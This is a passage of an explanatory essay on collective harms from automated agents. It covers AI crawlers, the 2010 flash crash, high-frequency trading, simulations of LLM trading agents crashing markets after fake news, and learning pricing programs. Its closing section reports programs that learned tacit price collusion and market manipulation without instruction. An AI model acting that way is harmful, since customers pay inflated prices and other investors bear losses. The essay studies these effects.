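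Blocking can also shut out assistants that are working for real customers. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) describes Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who tried out an AI assistant in October. More than twenty listings appeared on his eBay account within a short time. eBay mistook this for a break-in, deleted the listings and locked the account.

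### When open sites close

The first loss is the cost of serving the machines. A second comes when site owners protect themselves and also shut out people and projects that did no harm. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 websites whose text AI developers commonly use for training. Between 2023 and 2024, sites used *robots.txt* to fully restrict at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. A *robots.txt* file asks crawlers to stay away but cannot force them to, so it is more effective against academics, archivists and others who respect it than against the crawlers that prompted the restriction.

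In August 2025, Reddit decided to stop the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, from saving most of its site because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archive. Historians and people looking for deleted posts lost access to a public record, though they hadn't used any of Reddit's capacity, and no AI company had to compensate them.

Wikipedia has stayed open to readers, but it limits how fast bots can download its media and is trying to move commercial users to Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid service. *Mining the commons*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, compares its deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others to *enclosure*, the fencing of shared land for private gain. The comparison seems strained while anyone can still read and copy the articles for free. Charging heavy users for the load they cause is more like charging lorries a toll. The worry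 has more force where no free bulk copy exists. The commenter in the Signpost pointed out that Wikimedia's media files had no such copy, and that people can hold a foundation to account only if they can copy its work and start again elsewhere.

A site can also decline without closing, if its readers stop coming. The Pew Research Center found that Americans who saw an AI summary on Google in March 2025 clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of their visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Heise online reported that human visits to Wikipedia fell by about 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. Each person who relies on a summary saves some time, but Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation counts about 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. If the numbers of donors and editors also fell by 8%, Wikipedia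 would lose about 600,000 donors and 22,000 editors. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people who come for a single fact rarely donate or edit, but some long-standing editors must have started that way.

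## Trading algorithms and flash crashes

*Liquidity* is the ease with which people can buy or sell an asset without moving its price much. The trading programs that supply this shared resource can withdraw it within a second, and many of them may do so together. Websites, by comparison, usually take weeks or months to shut out crawlers. No single firm supplies enough liquidity to absorb a rush of sellers, and a firm that pulls out bears little of the resulting harm.

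### How an order book works

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each company's shares, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the best offers to buy are for 300 shares at $9.99, 500 at $9.98 and 200 at $9.90. Someone who needs to sell 100 shares at once gets $9.99 each, but someone selling 1,000 uses up all three offers and gets about $9.97 on average. The best remaining offer to buy might then be $9.50.

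Many of the offers come from *market makers*, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time. A firm that buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01 earns a *spread* of two cents a share. It doesn't want to own the shares for long, because a ten-cent fall in the price would cost it five times what it hopes to earn on each share. So it limits its holdings, and once it reaches the limit it sells, even at a poor price.

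If a market maker cancels its offers to buy at $9.99 and $9.98, the person selling 1,000 shares gets $9.90 each for the first 200 and perhaps $9.50 each for the rest. The seller receives $387 less in total, and the market maker bears none of that loss.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A *flash crash* is a steep fall in prices that happens and largely reverses within minutes. The best-known one took place in the United States on 6 May 2010. Staff of the country's two main market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in a joint report that autumn. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade that day in the market where the crash began.

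Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index of large American companies had fallen about 2.5%. In the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, standing offers to buy had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Each firm that cut its offers reduced its own risk on a volatile day but left fewer offers for anyone who later had to sell.

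At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. A seller can usually sell more in a busy market without moving the price, so this rule looks like a precaution against swamping the market. But volume is only a rough guide to liquidity. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Fast traders buy those and trade them back and forth, which raises the volume to 30,000. The program now sells 2,700 a minute, although nobody new wants to hold the contracts.

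In the flash crash of May 2010, a trading program sold faster as volume rose, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Much of the extra volume seems to have come from firms trying to sell what they had just bought. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour and found 16 that traded extremely often but held very little, which they called high-frequency traders. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. Shortly before 2:45 p.m., the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had collected, and the price dropped further. Over about 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators, who compared it to passing a hot potato.

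A fast trader that kept its holdings small protected itself from a large loss, but its sales pushed the price down for everyone else, and its trading made the market look more liquid than it was. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. Offers to buy remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

The exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic safeguard, then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

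By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. When futures became cheap relative to shares, some traders bought futures and sold shares to profit from the gap, as they do every day. Their purchases helped the futures market, but their sales moved the pressure to the stock exchanges.

Many market makers' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. They didn't know whether the prices were real, because some price feeds were running late. Exchanges might also cancel trades at absurd prices later, so a firm that had bought shares and resold them could be left with only one of the two trades. Suppose a market maker has an offer to buy 500 shares at $9.98 and sees other prices in the market drop by 8%. If the drop is real and someone accepts the offer, the firm loses about $400. If the drop is a data error, the firm earns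 perhaps $10 by leaving the offer in place. It would have to be about 98% sure of an error to do that, so almost any careful firm would withdraw.

Some firms withdrew completely, while others made smaller or less generous offers. For some shares, the only offers left were *stub quotes*, prices such as one cent that firms had posted only because they were required to quote, and never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 that afternoon, briefly traded at a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors, some of whom had left *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level.

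By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. CNNMoney put the value briefly erased at $1 trillion, which greatly overstates the lasting loss because people who did nothing got nearly all of it back. The exchanges also cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. But someone whose stop-loss order sold 200 shares at $25 lost $5,000 if the shares had been worth $50 before the drop and soon returned to that price. The buyer gained the same amount, so most of this harm was a transfer, though it came from people who had tried to be careful.

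### What caused the crash

The regulators put the most weight on the fund's sale. News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* quoted market participants who denied that its sale had caused the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* noted that some 250 firms had traded the contract between 2:00 and 3:00. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, also defended the seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale.

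The 9% figure is a weak defence, because the program would have aimed for 9% in any market, however few real buyers there were. The exchange's point about size is stronger, because two other programs had sold at least as many contracts in a day during the previous year, one of them run by the same company. The company's earlier sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, and the people running it considered price and time as well as volume. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. This suggests that the speed of the sale, in a market already short of buyers, mattered more than its size.

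Others blamed the fast traders. In a draft with the same main title, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) had concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The final version is more cautious. It compares second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price on the day of the crash and the three days before it. On ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy in the same seconds that prices rose and sell in the same seconds that they fell, and this pattern did not detectably change during the crash. The slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

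Fast traders may still have contributed to the crash, because a firm can follow the same rule every day and cause serious harm only when other people need to sell much more than usual. In the minutes before the trading pause, long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Fast traders and market makers together never held as many as 6,000. Most of the rest went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time, and those sales spread the fall to the stock market.

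Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2014) modelled how firms with simple, stable strategies might end up trading in circles. Two market makers with limits on their holdings trade on the same exchange. When one exceeds its limit, it sells the excess to the other, which may then exceed its own limit and sell the contracts back. If messages arrive late, a firm may also keep selling contracts that it has already sold. Prices can then swing violently without either firm intending it. The model shows that this can happen without complicated or aggressive strategies, but it can't show how much of the fall on 6 May came about this way.

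Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, was also manipulating the market that day. He placed large offers to sell that he intended to cancel, a practice called *spoofing*, which pushes the price down by making it look as if many people want to sell. US prosecutors charged him in 2015, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Prosecutors said his offers made up between a fifth and nearly a third of all waiting offers to sell E-minis during part of the day. His orders help explain why the market was so lopsided, but he had used the same method on many other days without a crash, and he cancelled his main orders shortly before the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) used the full order book to simulate the day and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash.

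Sudden falls like this also happened before computer trading. On 28 May 1962 the Dow fell 5.7%, its largest one-day fall in points since 1929, and within three days it had made up the whole loss. The ticker tape that reported prices ran more than an hour late, so investors traded without knowing the current price, much as firms did in 2010. SEC staff investigated and could not identify a single cause. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang that would fit both years. In this theory, market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a large, sudden sale because it is costly to be always ready to trade, so prices can crash without any bad news. The theory does not explain why the 2010 crash took minutes instead of days.

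These explanations mostly fit together. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The fund's sale best explains why the fall began when it did, the small limits on traders' holdings explain why it went so far, and the withdrawal of market makers explains the strangest prices in individual shares. Only the last two are clear aggregate externalities, since a single large seller set off the fall, whereas the email programs needed no such trigger.

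### Smaller crashes

Crashes in single shares are much more common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day across the whole market. Few people could have noticed one and reacted before it was over.

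The count of mini flash crashes doesn't show that fast traders caused them. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, put much of the blame on orders that take all the offers on one exchange without checking other exchanges for better prices. American shares trade on many exchanges, so each order book holds only part of the total liquidity, and an order that the whole market could easily absorb can exhaust one book.

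*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when one share made a large, sudden move, fast traders usually traded against the move and helped to absorb it, but when several shares did so at the same time, they took more liquidity than they supplied. A trader can spread its risk when only one share is in trouble, but not when many are, and all the other traders then reach their limits at about the same time. Fast traders may therefore make small crashes less severe but be unreliable in a large one.

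### The race for speed

Fast trading can also impose costs without a crash. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at $10.01 when public news makes it worth $10.05. Ten equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, and the other nine try to buy at the old price, a practice called *sniping*. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Otherwise it loses four cents a share. It covers these losses by widening its spread, so everyone who trades with it pays slightly more.

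Snipers seem to have been active in the E-mini market in 2010. On the three days before the crash, the fast traders studied by Kirilenko and colleagues made 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer. Their share of these purchases was 58% among the last 100 contracts traded before a price rise, and only 15% among the first 100 afterwards.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the design of the market creates this prize. An exchange that handles messages one by one has to put somebody first, even if everyone sees the news at the same time, so firms pay to be first. Suppose two firms evenly split $100 million a year from sniping, and one spends $20 million a year on a faster connection. It now wins every race and gains $30 million a year. If its rival buys the same connection, each firm again wins half the races, but both are $20 million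 a year worse off than when they started. Neither can safely give up its connection unless the other does too. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area, at a reported cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip by about three thousandths of a second.

Faster trading doesn't eliminate the profit from being first. Budish, Cramton and Shim compared S&P 500 futures in Chicago with a fund in New York that holds the same shares. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical gap between their prices lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, but the profit per contract from exploiting a gap hardly changed. The 2015 slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe the profits as looking like a constant. For this one pair, the total was about $75 million a year. Budish and his co-authors propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions,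 for instance one every tenth of a second, so that firms compete on price instead of speed. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested that this might also make small flash crashes less likely.

The total cost of the race was hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the firms that lose it. If a firm tries to accept an offer that has already gone, its failed message doesn't appear in the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used both failed and successful messages, obtained from the London Stock Exchange, for nine weeks of trading in the shares of 350 large companies in the autumn of 2015.

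The study found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the shares of each company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by between five and ten millionths of a second. A race was worth about £2 on average, and about a fifth of races lost money for the winner, judged by the price one second later. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and together they were worth more than £1,000 a day for each company's shares.

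Aquilina and colleagues estimated that sniping works like a tax of about half a hundredth of a percent on trading, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that the cost of liquidity would fall by 17% if exchanges removed the opportunity to snipe. They put the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. The London figures were measured directly, but the worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges and other years resemble London in 2015. Part of the $5 billion is a transfer to the winning firms, and the waste is what firms spend on cables, computers and skilled staff to win it.

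Six firms won 82% of the races. As with the email programs, an investor would hardly notice losing 50p on a trade, but here a handful of firms cause most of the loss. Having so few firms to regulate makes the race easier to end in principle, but each firm also has a lot of money to lose.

### What investors gained

The strongest argument for automated trading is that it made ordinary trades much cheaper. Until 1997, the New York Stock Exchange allowed no spread smaller than an eighth of a dollar on most shares. Someone who bought 200 shares at that spread and sold them before the market moved lost $25. With a one-cent spread, common today for heavily traded shares, the loss is $2.

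Trading algorithms were only part of the reason spreads narrowed, because the exchange also moved to smaller price steps in 1997 and again in 2001. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) isolates the effect of the algorithms by using a staged change at the exchange. In 2003 the exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, adding shares over several months, so automated trading became easier in some shares before others. Where automated trading increased, spreads narrowed, mainly for large companies.

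Aquilina and colleagues also accept that electronic trading has clearly improved liquidity and lowered trading costs overall, but they note that most of the fall in costs seems to have happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Ten years before their paper, firms commonly measured the race for speed in thousandths of a second, and by 2021 they used millionths and even billionths. The timing suggests that investors got most of the benefit from replacing people with computers, and much less from making those computers slightly faster than each other.

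Still, extra speed can help investors when market makers are the ones who get it. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Fast and Slow*, studied a faster connection that the Stockholm exchange offered for a fee. Most of the buyers were market makers, and liquidity improved even for traders who didn't buy it. This may be because market makers who can cancel old offers in time don't need such wide spreads. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found the opposite in the United States, where the fastest firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave. When heavy rain disrupted the signal and took away their lead, trading became cheaper for everyone else.

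## Whether AI traders make markets less stable

In May 2010, market makers withdrew at about the same time because each was protecting itself from the same danger. AI agents have further reasons to act alike, since many run on the same few models and read the same news. Even a slight similarity in their trading can cause large price swings when there are many agents.

### How a little similarity adds up

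Suppose each of N agents places one order a day. Count purchases as positive and sales as negative, and suppose that the orders average zero and have variance s². If any two agents' orders have correlation r, the variance of the total is

Ns²(1 + (N − 1)r)

The first part, Ns², is what the variance would be if the agents were independent. The rest comes from correlations between pairs of agents, and there are far more pairs than agents. With 1,000 independent agents whose orders each have a standard deviation of 100 shares, most purchases and sales cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 3,200 shares. If r is 0.1, that rises to about 32,000. Yet one agent's order then explains only 1% of the variation in another's, so someone who compared two agents would probably see no connection.

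The thousand agents now cause swings as large as ten independent traders would if each placed orders a hundred times bigger. Launching more agents adds almost no variety, because the effective number of independent traders, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), can't rise above 1/r, which is ten here.

The formula describes orders, not prices, and bigger swings in orders aren't always harmful. If a company has become more valuable, agents that all buy its shares bring the price to the right level sooner. The swings can be harmful when the agents all act on the same false information, or all need to sell when few people want to buy.

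### How alike the models are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, five times each. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, since trading on that gap corrects the price, and compared the rest. The remaining parts were so similar that averaging over any number of models would remove at most about half of a single model's variance. By the formula above, r is about 0.5, so averaging over a crowd of such models reduces variance about as much as averaging over two independent traders.

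More capable models resembled each other more, while coming from the same company made no detectable difference. The evidence is thin, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The remainder also included reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, which every model saw, so some of the similarity may be good judgement applied to the same facts.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, however, found less herding when it repeated classic experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more than people do on their own private information and less on what the market was doing, although they could be led to follow others when told to maximise profit. This suggests that AI traders may copy each other less than people do, but two agents that ignore each other can still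 make the same mistake if they share a model or a source of news.

### Agreement about false news

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one share, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. The agents in each run all used the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), and the other traders bought and sold at random. As agents replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were agents, the remaining gap was about $1.30 to $2.10. The agents' similarity did no harm in this market, but random traders are easy to beat, and the agents received an estimate of the true value.

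The risk in the paper's title appeared when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments said the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With only AI agents trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models' orders always did so when the commentary was harmless.

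This is good evidence that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. The claim that more capable models make the problem worse has less support. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and was wrong most often, but three models with three runs per setting are too few to establish a trend. The agents would also have read the same comments even if their models had been unrelated.

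Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tried to find the number of agents at which such agreement causes a crash. They first gave three models 300 shares each and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they almost always sold all their shares.

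The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent acted once every four minutes, following the decisions the models had made in the first test. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. One agent's sale lowered the price by about 12 cents before those traders responded. The table shows how often the price fell at least 5% after the fake report.

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a crash |
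|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |

The other two models gave similar results. Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, and selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes in the same market would lower the price by just 2.6%. The agents cause a crash because they sell within the same four minutes, faster than the other traders buy.

The price recovers within minutes. With 400 agents, their owners end up 5.2% worse off on average than if they had kept their shares, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 holding. An owner would have done better to keep the shares even if everyone else sold, unlike an email sender in the earlier model, who gains from sending one more message even though the group loses. Most of the owners' loss goes to the people who bought at the low price, who may include the person who made up the report.

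Some models also sell just because the price is falling. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash about as large as the one in 2010. The price fell 9.2% without any AI agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 23.7% with 800. With 800 Gemini agents it fell only 11.6%, because they bought some shares once the price had dropped. Luna agents didn't trade on price changes alone and had no effect on the fall.

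### The same risk rule

A program may sell because of a risk rule outside its AI model. One common rule caps the volatility of a client's savings. Suppose the cap is 12% a year and the volatility of her savings rises to 24%. The program then sells half of her shares, regardless of the model's forecast for them. Programs with similar rules sell at about the same time, which can raise volatility and trigger more selling. Before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60–90 billion with formulas that sold as prices fell.

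Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled what might happen if AI agents managed many people's savings this way. The agents followed equations, and no language models took part. Kohli used chatbot market shares to estimate how many clients would rely on the same model, and put the average correlation between agents' opinions at about 0.49. At that correlation, millions of clients would be equivalent to about two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a great many AI companies would raise that number only to 3.5. A key input is Ross and colleagues' estimate of how alike the models are, so the two results don't independently confirm each other.

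Market-wide selling didn't increase when more clients shared a model, because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The risk rules moved money out of shares altogether. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents pushed the index down by at least 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market, and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. Volatility over ten years hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility could miss the problem.

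Kohli compared these agents with older automated advisers with the same opinions that reviewed each client once a month, on different days. The older advisers caused about half to two-thirds as much selling in bad periods as the agents did, though each estimate averages just three runs.

In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with a tenth of the market deepened the fall from about 40% to 48%. In a replay of 2008, they made the fall slightly smaller because they sold early and began buying again before the market bottomed. These results depend heavily on how many agents follow risk rules. Kohli assumed that half of agents cap volatility and that 30% halve their shareholdings after a 15% loss, but had no count of how many real agents do either.

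### Runs and bubbles

Investors' withdrawals can also cause trouble. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a fund whose investors can withdraw early. If many do, the fund has to sell assets cheaply and the remaining investors bear the loss. Investors should leave a hopeless fund and stay in one that could survive even if everyone withdrew. In between, each investor should do what the others do.

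The researchers compared language models with *Q-learning* programs, which learn by trial and error which action pays best. These programs all withdrew, even from a sound fund. In *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the article, they withdrew from sound funds only when the funds' investments carried a risk of default.

Suppose staying pays $110 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $99, while withdrawing always pays $95. A program that experiences a couple of defaults early in its training will estimate that staying pays less than $95 on average and start withdrawing. After that it seldom stays, so it has few chances to correct the estimate. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. If other programs are also learning to withdraw, their withdrawals make staying even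 less profitable.

The language models never withdrew from a sound fund. But in the middle range, copies of the same model with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some of them withdrew. Giving each copy slightly different private information about the fund made their decisions more alike, because each then had a reason to prefer one choice.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 language models produce price bubbles. Six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price. In each of 50 periods, the price was their average forecast plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, but about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so even a forecast far above the asset's worth can turn out nearly right.

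When all six agents used the same model, four of the models always produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. One model sometimes did, and ten never did. Human participants in an earlier version of the experiment produced bubbles in five of six groups, so the AI agents were not unusually prone to them.

When the researchers put six different models together, a bubble appeared in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the models formed bubbles among their own copies. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60, or very close to it, among their own copies, but followed the trend when others did. This was reasonable, since a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 400. When Gemini-3-Flash was placed with five trend-followers, it earned more than they did by predicting their forecasts, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious,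 which slowed the bubbles but earned it less.

Saxena and colleagues tried only one mixture of six models. Their agents held no shares and had no money to lose, and nobody in the market could profit by betting against a bubble.

### Holding out for another cent

A market can also work badly because its traders are too reluctant to trade. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models instead of people. Each of eleven buyers is given the most it can pay, and each of eleven sellers is given the least it can accept. In theory, they should make six trades a round at about $2. The table shows each model's results in the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs.

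| Traders | Trades | Typical distance of prices from $2 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time until the round ended. Each was trying to keep a little more profit, and many pairs never made trades that could have benefited both. The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to compare model sizes. Rounds also stopped after 300 turns, so slow bargainers might have agreed eventually.

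The experiment had no sudden sales or false news, so it provides little evidence about crashes. But it suggests that liquidity could fall if AI agents replaced people without a change in market rules.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because their agents share different things. In Kohli's model, a false signal sent only to the clients of an AI company with 80% of the market lowered share prices by about 1%. The same signal lowered prices by 0.2% when it went only to the clients of one of ten equally large companies. When every company's clients received it, prices fell by about 1.2%, however the clients were divided among the companies. Using several models therefore protects a market well against a fault in one of them, but not against false information that they all act on. When Wang and Saxena mixed their three models, 200 agents still caused a crash in 92%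 of runs after the fake report.

Sharing a model can even make a market more stable if the model is sceptical. Wang and Saxena also tested the models on a false 2013 report of explosions at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold. Luna almost always held, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation, and a market full of Luna agents was unaffected.

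The researchers gave the agents five different investing styles, with mixed results. Groups of 200 DeepSeek agents then caused a crash after the fake report in only 4% of runs, but groups of 400 still caused one every time. One of the styles, following price trends, also led some Luna agents to sell into falling markets, which Luna agents had not done before.

Assumptions about liquidity matter just as much. When Wang and Saxena doubled the strength of the traders who buy below $100, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did. Timing had a similar effect. When each agent acted on its own schedule, from once a minute to once every ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%.

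Liquidity also helps explain why Wang and Saxena found a sudden threshold and Kohli didn't. In Kohli's model, the effect on prices grows with the square root of the amount sold, so four times the selling moves the price only twice as far. In Wang and Saxena's model, the effect is proportional to the amount sold, and each sale moves the price up to five times as much as normal when prices are volatile. The square-root rule describes ordinary large trades fairly well, but it may not hold in a crisis like that of 2010 if buyers disappear.

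Learning from losses could make agents safer or more dangerous. The Q-learning programs learned to withdraw money from sound funds, and the forecasters learned to join bubbles. Wang and Saxena's agents did not learn, so they would believe a second fake report as readily as the first. Real owners would probably change their agents' instructions or switch them off after such a loss, but that would not prevent the first crash.

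### How much AI agents really trade

Real markets don't yet look much like these simulations. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) said that trading firms were using more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, not for fully autonomous trading. Such systems are hard to predict, and hard to test for markets that change quickly. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That category includes much more than AI agents, and estimates this high often refer to all automated trading.

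Small investors may be adopting AI faster. According to Wang and Saxena, the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Most of these users probably ask for advice and place the orders themselves. Placing orders themselves slows their trading, but people who ask the same model the same question may still get the same answer.

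The agents could have many accounts but little money. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 accounts held $20,000, the total would be $3 billion, less than a hundredth of 1% of the value of American shares, while Kohli's scenarios start at 1%. The risk is more plausible in the shares of a small company. In a version of Wang and Saxena's market with five times the liquidity, 1,500 agents, equal to just 1% of Robinhood's total, caused a crash every time. For that to happen in a real market, the agents would all have to own the same share and react to the same news.

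Research on trading agents is growing quickly but seldom addresses these questions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and found 80 that tested systems by the results of their trading decisions. Only 47 of those reported how they dealt with trading costs. Many such tests use past prices, which don't react to the agent's orders and so can't reveal crowding. The Bank of England is helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market in which central banks can watch language models manage portfolios.

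No public investigation appears to have traced a real crash to AI agents built on language models. However, Wang and Saxena blame older automated trading programs for briefly wiping $136 billion off share values in response to the false message from the hacked Associated Press account. The lack of a confirmed case involving AI agents is only weak evidence that they are safe, because they still control little money. A small crash might also be hard to attribute to them, because trading records generally show which account placed an order but not which model generated it or what input the model had just received.

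## Price-fixing and market manipulation without instructions

Pricing programs can arrive at *tacit collusion*, which means prices held above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, even if their owners have never been in contact. When all sellers keep their prices high, they all gain at their customers' expense, whereas email programs that crowd a channel hurt each other as well as the people they write to. Other programs have learned to profit by distorting a market price, also without being told to.

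Much of the customers' loss is a transfer to the sellers, like the translator's lost fee. But the higher price also stops some people from buying who would have bought at the competitive price, and nobody gains what they lose.

### How a program learns not to cut its price

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each has a program that picks a high or a low price every morning. If both charge the high price, each makes $1,000 a day. If both charge the low price, each makes $600. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and makes $1,300, while the other makes $300.

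A program that looks only one day ahead will choose the low price whatever its rival does, so two such programs make $600 each. Now suppose the programs also track what happens afterwards. The first station's program tries the low price one morning and makes an extra $300. The second program has learned that when its rival's price is low, it makes $600 if it cuts its own price and $300 if it doesn't, so it cuts its price the next morning. Both prices stay low for two days before the programs' experiments bring them back up. Over the three days, the first station makes $2,500, instead of the $3,000 it could have made by leaving its price alone.

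After a few such experiences, the first program rates price cuts as a bad choice, and the second learns the same from its own attempts. Both stations now charge the high price every day, although neither program has sent a message or received an order to cooperate.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this from scratch. The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that led programs to withdraw money from sound funds. Two sellers each paid 1 to make a product and chose among 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the previous period. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. The researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

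The sellers ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competitive sellers. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the seller that made them. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a cut, priced almost competitively, and programs that gave little weight to future profits did much the same.

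### German petrol stations

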